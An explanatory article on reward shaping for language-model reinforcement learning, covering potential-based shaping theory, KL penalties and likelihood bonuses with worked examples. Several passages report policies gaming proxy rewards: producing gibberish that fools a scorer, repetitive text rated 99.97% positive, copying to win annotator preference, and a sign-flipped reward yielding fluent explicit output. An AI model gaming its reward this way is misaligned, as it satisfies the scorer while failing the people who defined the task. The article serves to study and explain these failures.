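# Reward shaping for language models: how KL and likelihood terms keep text fluent and change what is learned

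## Background: training a language model on a reward

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of documents, then usually on example answers to instructions. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The grade for the task (the task reward) is often only part of what the algorithm maximises. Developers add auxiliary terms, such as a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model or a bonus for predictable wording, mainly to keep the text fluent. Reinforcement learning researchers call such additions reward shaping, and they have an older theory about when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.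 This question is less settled for language models, because a term that keeps the text fluent can also change what the model learns to do.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the vocabulary size at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model takes a prompt and the text it has produced so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until a special end token is picked.

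Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, model this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each action fully determines the next state, which is the old state with the new token appended. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the model produces the end token and the scorer grades the whole response. Rewards are normally not discounted, so a long response is not penalized for receiving its reward later.

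A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and here the policy is the language model itself. Multiplying its token probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the complete response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

One can treat the policy as a distribution over the next token or as a single distribution over finished responses. The second view is enough to work out which policy scores best when the reward depends only on the finished text. The token view matters when reward is given before the response is finished.

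Training often involves a second, frozen model, called the reference model. It supplies probabilities to compare with those of the model being trained. The reference model is typically a copy saved after supervised training on example answers, as in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

### Where the reward comes from

For qualities like helpfulness or tone, developers usually train the scorer on human judgments. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formula, given in Lambert's lecture slides *Course Prereqs*, the probability that annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If r₁ is higher than r₂ by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher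 by 0.5, the probability is 62%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

A reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality people actually want. The two can differ, sometimes for ordinary reasons. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, and that reward models, like other neural networks, score some inputs very inaccurately. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward.

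In mathematics and programming, a program can supply a verifiable reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution, or running the code against tests, and returning 1 or 0. The training loop is otherwise the same, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, judges such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. However, they assess less of the response. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a clear derivation and to a page of garbled, half-English text that ends in the right number.

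### How the reward changes the model

The plain objective is the average reward over the policy's own responses, J(π) = E[R(x, y)]. Ordinary supervised training cannot maximise it directly, because that training needs a correct next token at each position and the reward is only one number for the whole response. The algorithm also cannot differentiate through the discrete choice of a token.

Policy-gradient methods get round this by trial. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, samples responses, works out for each one the parameter change that would make it more probable, and scales that change by the reward:

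∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The algorithm first subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. If the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated, subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Responses above the baseline then become more probable and those below it less so. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) builds on this comparison within a group. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, also clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the sample, which discourages large single updates. This clipping does not tie the policy to the reference model, so many small updates can still move the policy far from it.

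### Measuring predictability, spread and drift

The auxiliary terms all use a few quantities, which a toy language from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, can illustrate. Its only words are red, green and blue. A uniform model gives each word probability 1/3 at every position. A skewed model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The example text is "red red red red blue".

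The log-probability of a text is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. Logarithms turn a long product of probabilities, which a computer could round to zero, into a sum. The skewed model gives the text probability 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.041, so the log-probability is −3.20 in natural logarithms. Under the uniform model it is −5.49.

Longer texts have lower probabilities simply because they are longer. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the T tokens before undoing the logarithm:

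perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × log-probability )

The perplexity is 1.89 under the skewed model and exactly 3 under the uniform one, which can be read as the effective number of choices per word. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and figures from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Low perplexity means only that the text was predictable under the model. For example, "red red red red red" has a perplexity of 1.25 under the skewed model, lower than that of the original text, because it repeats the most likely word.

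Entropy measures how widely a distribution p spreads its probability. It is calculated from the distribution alone, without any text, as H(p) = −Σ p log p. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The uniform model has an entropy of 1.10 nats per word and the skewed one 0.64. A model that always produced "red" would have an entropy of zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

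KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.46 nats from the skewed distribution to the uniform one, and 0.51 from uniform to skewed. Language-model training usually puts the policy first and the reference model second, so the average runs over the policy's own responses. This direction is called the reverse KL, and "KL" without qualification refers to it from here on. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this divergence grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts very little. It increases much less when the policy stops giving some responses.

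### What the reward alone makes optimal

Suppose one prompt has just four possible responses, with these numbers:

| Response | Reference probability | Log-probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct and ordinary | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: mediocre | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: correct but unusual | 0.0999 | −2.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: gibberish that fools the scorer | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.5 | 0 |

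The scorer is accurate on A, B and C and badly wrong on D. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has an average proxy reward of 0.65. Its average true reward is also 0.65, because D appears only once in ten thousand samples. The policy's entropy is 0.80 nats.

Now maximise the proxy reward and nothing else. The objective is a weighted average of the four rewards, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it reaches that entry only when all the weight sits there. The optimum, meaning the policy that scores highest on the whole objective, therefore produces D every time. The proxy reward is 1.5, the true reward is zero and so is the entropy. The reference probabilities appear nowhere in the objective, so the fact that D was a one-in-ten-thousand oddity does not count against it. (A KL penalty brings those probabilities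 back in, and its optimum is a reweighted copy of the reference model.)

Korbak and colleagues state the general result that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or only on the tied responses if several tie. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. Without D in the table, the scorer is perfect, but B's share still goes to zero. Every split between A and C earns the same reward of 1.0, even if the policy answers C every time, so a perfectly accurate reward can still replace ordinary wording with odd wording.

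Korbak and colleagues note that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, though they partly accept that collapse does no harm in translation or summarisation, where only the single best output is needed. Some methods also need varied samples, because they get better answers by combining many responses.

The optimum describes where training would end up, but the policy can look quite different along the way. Suppose the policy in the example has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The expected policy gradient for each score is the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the current average. At the start this is +0.070 for A, +0.035 for C, −0.105 for B and less than +0.0001 for D. Early training therefore works as intended, moving probability from the mediocre response to the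 correct ones. As B disappears, the average reward climbs towards 1.0 and the gradients for A and C shrink. D's reward is still 0.5 above the average, so its probability keeps growing, at first very slowly because it is so small. A short run may end far from the optimum, but a long one will get close to it, provided that D is sampled at all.

Real failures are less tidy than those in the table. Lambert's examples of over-optimised models include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. That reasoning is fluent, so it would be hard to catch with a term that scores only the wording.

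### Early reports of degenerate text

The problem is older than today's chat models. Korbak and colleagues list reports of lost fluency or variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation, most of them from 2017 to 2021.

The clearest case of a score rising while readability falls is in summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on news articles with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE measures how many word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Supervised training alone reached 38.30 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version. Reinforcement learning alone scored highest of the three methods they compared, at 41.16, but its summaries were the least readable and often ended in truncated sentences. They then mixed in the ordinary supervised loss, which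 raises the probability of the human-written summary, arguing that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does. ROUGE-1 dropped to 39.87, and the summaries became readable again.

The evidence from translation concerns variety more than broken sentences. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, took next-token distributions from a translation model and gave every token the same reward, so that there was nothing to learn. A single REINFORCE step still lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. The algorithm raises whatever it happens to sample, and it mostly samples what is already likely. (Subtracting the average reward would cancel this particular effect, since every token would then score zero.)

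They also tried an informative reward that gave 2 to one target token, 1 to the ten tokens that started out most probable, and 0 to the rest. Over 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, making the policy nearly deterministic. Yet a target that began as the third or fourth most probable token had still not become the most probable one.

In a full German–English system the change was milder. Entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. Choshen and colleagues suspected that gains like this came from sharpening the distribution and had little to do with the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested this by making the distributions sharper or flatter, and found that improvements in BLEU did not depend on sharpening. Policy-gradient training still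 generally sharpened the distributions in those experiments, so there is better evidence that sharpening occurs than that it explains the gains.

By 2019, Jaques and colleagues had adopted a penalty on KL divergence from a pretrained model for dialogue, called KL-control. Developers later built the same penalty into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

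## Reward shaping in its original sense: when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward, so designers add smaller rewards along the way to guide it. They still want the policy that is best for the original task, and the theory concerns which added rewards are certain to leave that policy unchanged.

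### A bonus that taught a bicycle to go in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward whenever the circle took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

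Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 to the reward for each step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back now total (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and since nothing limits the repetitions, going back and forth forever earns more than the 100 for entering the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal fixes this, because a step forward and a step back then total −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

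Similar mistakes still occur when a language model writes the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid-world games. They warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the ending. In one game, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with a reward function the model wrote in one attempt, though results varied a lot between runs. In another, repeated revision of the reward function raised success from 2% to 98%. None of these rewards was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so a bonus can be very useful without that guarantee.

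### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised the remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. For a move from s to s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, and γ = 1 means no discounting. In Klassen's row, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3. The theorem is that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potentials, subject to a condition on how episodes end.

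The proof takes one line. Add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the process runs forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

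The same sum works from any state. The value of taking action a in state s, usually written Q(s, a), becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions available in s lose the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, but a good one makes learning easier. If Φ(s) equalled the best return obtainable from s, every state would have an optimal value of zero after shaping, leaving little to learn. In one grid-world experiment, moves succeeded about 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or −10 for a state eight squares away. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

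They also proved that the form is necessary, in a limited sense. Any bonus that does not fit the formula makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks, so invariance cannot be guaranteed without knowing more about the task. In a particular task, such a bonus may be harmless. Adding 0.1 to a response worth 0.5, for example, does not change which response is best if the best one is worth 1.0. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmless bonuses outside the potential-based form exist in any non-trivial environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

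### What happens when the episode ends

Most practical tasks end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, while the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting potential is 0. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the final state with no task reward. With discounting, it learns the same preference whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

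The solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero, so that the last step takes away whatever bonus the agent gained by reaching states with high potential. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last transition, but that doesn't work because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end, where nothing cancels it.

With a single goal and no discounting, the problem disappears because every finished episode ends with the same potential. With discounting, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) still depends on how many steps the episode took, so even a single goal needs a potential of zero. The problem also arises when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the state at the cut-off then counts as final and needs a potential of zero, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in an episode that continues.

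### A token's log-probability as a potential difference

In text generation, every distinct response is a different ending. The next steps are an original application of the theorem to this case, with no published source.

Let the potential be the log-probability that the reference model gives to the text so far:

Φ(x, y₁ … y_t) = log π_ref(y₁ … y_t | x)

Each new token adds its own log-probability to Φ. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, this gives

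Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) = log π_ref(y_{t+1} | s_t)

A reward for each token's log-probability under the reference model is exactly a potential difference, where the potential is the log-probability of the text so far. This reward can still change the best policy, because the per-token rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole response, which varies between responses.

The log-likelihood bonus doesn't meet the terminal condition, so it can change the best policy. The potential is log 1 = 0 before the first token and the log-probability of the whole response after the last, so the bonuses add up to log π_ref(y | x), which differs from one response to another.

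Suppose a response has two tokens, the second being the end token, with reference probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The bonuses are −0.693 and −1.609, which sum to −2.303, the logarithm of 0.1. Setting the final potential to zero adds 2.303 to the last step. The second token then receives −1.609 + 2.303 = +0.693 (allowing for rounding), which cancels the first token's −0.693. An unlikely response with a total of −9 would have 9 added. The bonuses now sum to zero for every response, which restores invariance but also removes the incentive to be fluent.

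The four responses from the previous section show how the optimum moves. Here the log-probability has a weight of 0.1:

| Response | Proxy reward | Weighted log-probability | Total | Total after payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct and ordinary | 1.0 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| B: mediocre | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| C: correct but unusual | 1.0 | −0.23 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| D: gibberish that fools the scorer | 1.5 | −0.92 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

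The best response is A without payback and D again with it. Without payback, a weight below about 0.07 makes the bonus too small to displace D, and above about 0.40 the mediocre B wins because it is the most predictable.

This result applies to any fixed per-token bonus, not just log-probabilities. A bicycle can return to a place it has already visited, and the potential-based form prevents it from collecting extra reward each time. A text state contains every token so far, so generation never returns to an earlier state and each state has only one history. Any fixed per-token bonus can therefore be written as a potential difference, with Φ as its running total. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per token has a potential equal to 0.01 times the length, yet it still favors longer responses. For text, the potential-based form doesn't rule out any such bonus, and the guarantee depends entirely on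 the final potential.

### Why a term that makes the optimum fluent cannot be invariant

A more general argument does not depend on potentials at all:

1. No policy that is optimal for the task reward alone produces fluent text.
2. Once the auxiliary term is added, the optimal policy produces fluent text.
3. A policy-invariant term leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was.

The term is not policy-invariant. If it were, the fluent policy in the second premise would also be optimal for the task reward alone, which contradicts the first premise.

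Only the first premise is open to factual dispute, since the second describes the developer's goal and the third is a definition. The first premise holds in the table, where D has the highest reward. The summarisation system trained purely on ROUGE scored highest and was the least readable, which suggests that the premise can also hold in practice, although a training run doesn't show which policy is optimal.

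The premise fails when a fluent response ties for the highest reward. Without D in the table, A and C tie at 1.0, and a small likelihood bonus then selects A, which was already optimal. This strictly violates invariance, because C is no longer optimal, but it does not reduce the task reward. Such ties are common when a checker returns only 1 or 0, so a weak fluency term is most likely to be harmless with that kind of checker. A term that is too strong can still favour a predictable wrong answer over a correct one.

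Whether an added reward should leave the best policy unchanged depends on the task reward. The original theory assumes that the task reward is right and that the only problem is slow learning. If a reward model gives its highest score to gibberish, the best policy under that reward writes gibberish, and a developer has no reason to preserve it.

### Does this matter if training stops early?

Developers usually stop training long before the policy is optimal. A shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged might therefore keep the text readable for the length of a real run, even if it could not do so forever.

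There is little reason to expect this with the most common methods. Some algorithms, including basic REINFORCE and GRPO, give each response a single score. After payback, the log-probability terms add up to zero for every response, so the scores and updates are the same as without them. Other algorithms credit each token only with the rewards that follow it. The bonuses from a given state s onwards then add up to −Φ(s), which was fixed before the model chose the next token, so they act like a baseline and leave the expected update unchanged.

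Li, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *RED* that potential-based shaping also leaves the advantage unchanged. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. PPO uses the advantage for its updates, so shaping would have no effect at any stage of training if the estimates were exact. In practice, PPO relies on a value network, a second network that predicts future reward imperfectly, and shaping can make those predictions easier or harder to learn.

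A potential-based bonus can change what training finds, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, such a bonus has the same effect as starting from different value estimates, which the learner then corrects through experience. A log-probability potential would give likely text a higher initial estimate, so the learner might explore it first. However, a language model already produces likely text when reinforcement learning begins, so this would probably add little.

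An invariant method can also slow learning. Forbes and colleagues tested three earlier invariant methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. One of them lets exploration bonuses accumulate and subtracts them all on the last step, much like the payback of 2.303. None of the three did better than the ordinary, non-invariant bonus. Forbes and colleagues then designed a new invariant method that did do better. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is preferred.

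Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, instead fade the bonus to zero during training. The bonus can then have any form, because the last stretch of training uses the task reward alone. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and the agent still learned the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. But a fluency bonus would no longer protect the text in that last stretch, so the policy could drift towards garbled text if the task reward favours it.

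### Invariant shaping in language-model training

Some methods for language models do satisfy the theorem's conditions. They aim to show the model which tokens earned the reward, and they do not change the ranking of finished responses.

RED (reward redistribution) is the clearest case. Li and colleagues have the reward model score the text after every token, instead of only at the end, and reward each token with the change in score. Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.1, and the text scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 after its first, second and third tokens. The token rewards are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, the final score minus the prompt's score. Every response to that prompt loses the same 0.1. In the theorem's terms, the potential is the reward model's score for unfinished text and zero for finished text. Unlike the likelihood bonus, RED keeps the true final reward.

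Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO and with attention-based credit, an earlier method that assigns rewards to tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token matters to the model's computation. Although all three methods deliver or redistribute the same final score, the average reward-model score on a question-answering dataset with LLaMA-7B was 1.46 for PPO, 3.48 for RED and −0.43 for attention-based credit. Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights are a poor measure of which tokens earned the score.

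RED still beat ordinary PPO after random noise was added to its token rewards and the last reward was corrected to keep the total the same, so its advantage does not depend entirely on accurate token rewards.

The gains were less consistent when GPT-4 judged the responses. With LLaMA-7B, RED raised the share of wins against the supervised model from 33.5% to 59.5%. With LLaMA3-8B, wins rose from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. In a separate experiment that balanced helpfulness against harm, adding RED to one algorithm increased the helpfulness score, while the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. Shaping can therefore change how a trained model behaves even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, and faster progress on a proxy reward can expose that reward's flaws sooner.

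More recently, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a network to predict how much of a response remains. Its target is −(1 − γᴸ), where L is the number of tokens left. With γ = 0.99, this is −0.63 at 100 tokens from the end and −0.10 at 10. They suggest using the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end token, so that tokens that bring the response closer to finishing earn a bonus. The total bonus is the same for every response to a prompt, so the best policy is unchanged, whereas an ordinary length penalty favors shorter responses and can change which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with this bonus, so its practical benefit is unknown.

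They recommend freezing the length model first, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy trains. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, instead keep updating a learned potential throughout training, citing a 2012 proof that the best policy still stays the same. The proof covers bonuses that add a state's potential when the agent arrives and later subtract that same value, even if the potential has since changed, so the two still cancel.

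Behboudian and colleagues show that a method that learns its potential from a person's advice during training can settle on a worse policy, although its inventors had claimed that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential depended on the action as well as the state, so what remained after the cancellation also depended on the action. When they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning.

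For text, if one version of the potential scores every step of a response and the end counts as zero, the sum still telescopes and the bonuses add up to minus the prompt's potential. Developers could therefore update the potential between batches without changing how the responses within a batch rank. The value network's targets would still change with each update, which is a good practical reason to freeze the potential.

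## The KL penalty: what it makes optimal

A term that makes the text fluent usually has to change the best policy, so a developer needs to know what the new best policy is. For the KL penalty, the answer is an exact formula. The objective for a given prompt is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. With β = 0 this is the plain objective, and the optimal model in the four-response example always outputs gibberish. With a very large β, the optimal model is almost the same as the reference model.

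### From melodies to human feedback

The penalty comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a network that composed melodies. After the network had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs, 63% of the notes it produced were in excessively repeated runs. Rewards for following rules of composition, combined with the original network's probabilities, cut this to almost zero. Training on the rules alone lowered the average log-probability of a note under the original network to −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. All three versions that used the original network's probabilities stayed above that level, and listeners rated their melodies higher than the original network's.

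A second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, went less well. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the model shifted towards simple molecules with a lot of carbon. These scored well on other parts of the reward, and carbon was already likely under the original network. A penalty for departing from that network does little to discourage text that is already likely under it.

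Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human choices. From each response's reward they subtracted β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average over the policy's responses is β KL(π ‖ π_ref). They wanted the penalty to spread probability, as an entropy bonus does, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. Annotators judged the style of a story's continuation, and the task also relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

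They also trained a policy without the KL penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy continued every sampled story with the same words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated the policy's output 99.97% positive.

### Deriving the best policy

The KL divergence is the policy's average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Putting this into the objective and taking out a factor of −β gives

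J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form follows from the objective, whichever training algorithm a developer uses.

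In the four-response example with β = 0.1, the multipliers are e^10 = 22,026 for A and C, e^5 = 148 for B and e^15 = 3.27 million for D. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 4,405 for A, 104 for B, 2,200 for C and 327 for D. These sum to 7,037, so A's share is 0.63. Other values of β give the following optima:

| β | A: ordinary, correct | B: mediocre | C: unusual, correct | D: gibberish | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
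| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.015 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 7.88 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the reward removes almost all of the mediocre answers, but one response in twenty is gibberish. Halving β makes most responses gibberish.

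A training run may not reach π\*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After two million training continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at small KL, because at larger KL the optimum consists mostly of responses that the reference model almost never produces, and a sample would need to be enormous to contain them.

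### The exchange rate between reward and probability

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses cancels Z, which leaves an identity that needs no sum over all possible texts:

log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

An extra reward of β therefore makes up for a reference probability about 2.7 times lower. In the example, D is 2,000 times less likely than A under the reference model, but its reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies D's probability relative to A's by e^5 ≈ 148, which is too little to make D more likely than A. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^10 ≈ 22,026, and D becomes more likely. The two are equally likely when β = 0.5 / ln 2000 ≈ 0.066.

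*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests the identity on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs, including two groups of good ones. Their rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and their reference log-probabilities are about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The identity predicts that the policy's preference switches between the groups at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In the simulations, the trained policy favoured the likelier group at β = 0.15 and the better-rewarded group at β = 0.10.

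When β is small, even a small difference in reward changes the odds enormously. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, or more than 10^43. When two rewards are equal, β has no effect on the odds, so A and C keep their ratio of 2 to 1 in every row of the table. This affects how varied the model's outputs are.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text, but runs with the same β and different random seeds still sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β automatically,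 raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL was too high and lowering it when the KL was too low.

Their target for positive sentiment was 10 nats per continuation. A policy that always gives one response, with reference probability p, has a KL of −log p. It could therefore stay within 10 nats while always giving a response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts. Always producing D gives a KL of 9.21 nats, also within the target. A limit on the average divergence doesn't stop a policy from always giving a particular bad response, unless the reference model writes that response so rarely that the KL would exceed the limit.

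### Fluent text with the opposite aim

In the formula for π\*, the reference model determines which texts are plausible and the reward determines which of those become more common. During their sentiment work at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug in a code change that reversed the reward's effect but preserved the reference model's. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually produce incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. In effect, training maximised E[−r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), whose optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(−r(y)/β).

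In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the instructions told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

With the reward reversed in the four-response example and β = 0.1, B's share is 0.997, because B is both likely and poorly rewarded. If the penalty also had the wrong sign, the objective would favor diverging from the reference model, and the easiest way to do that in real text is to write extremely improbable strings. The penalty kept OpenAI's faulty model fluent but did not correct what it was trained to do.

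A flawed reward can have a similar effect without any bug. In the summarisation experiments, which also used the penalty, annotators were told to mark down inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons respectively, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

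### Two terms in one penalty

Separating the logarithm of the ratio splits the penalty into an entropy term and a likelihood term:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)]

The entropy H(π) rewards the policy for spreading its probability. The expected log-probability rewards it for writing text that the reference model finds likely. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the entropy is 0.86 nats and the expected log-probability is −2.16, which add up to −1.30. (The likelihood term without the entropy is a likelihood bonus, and its optimum is generally a single response.)

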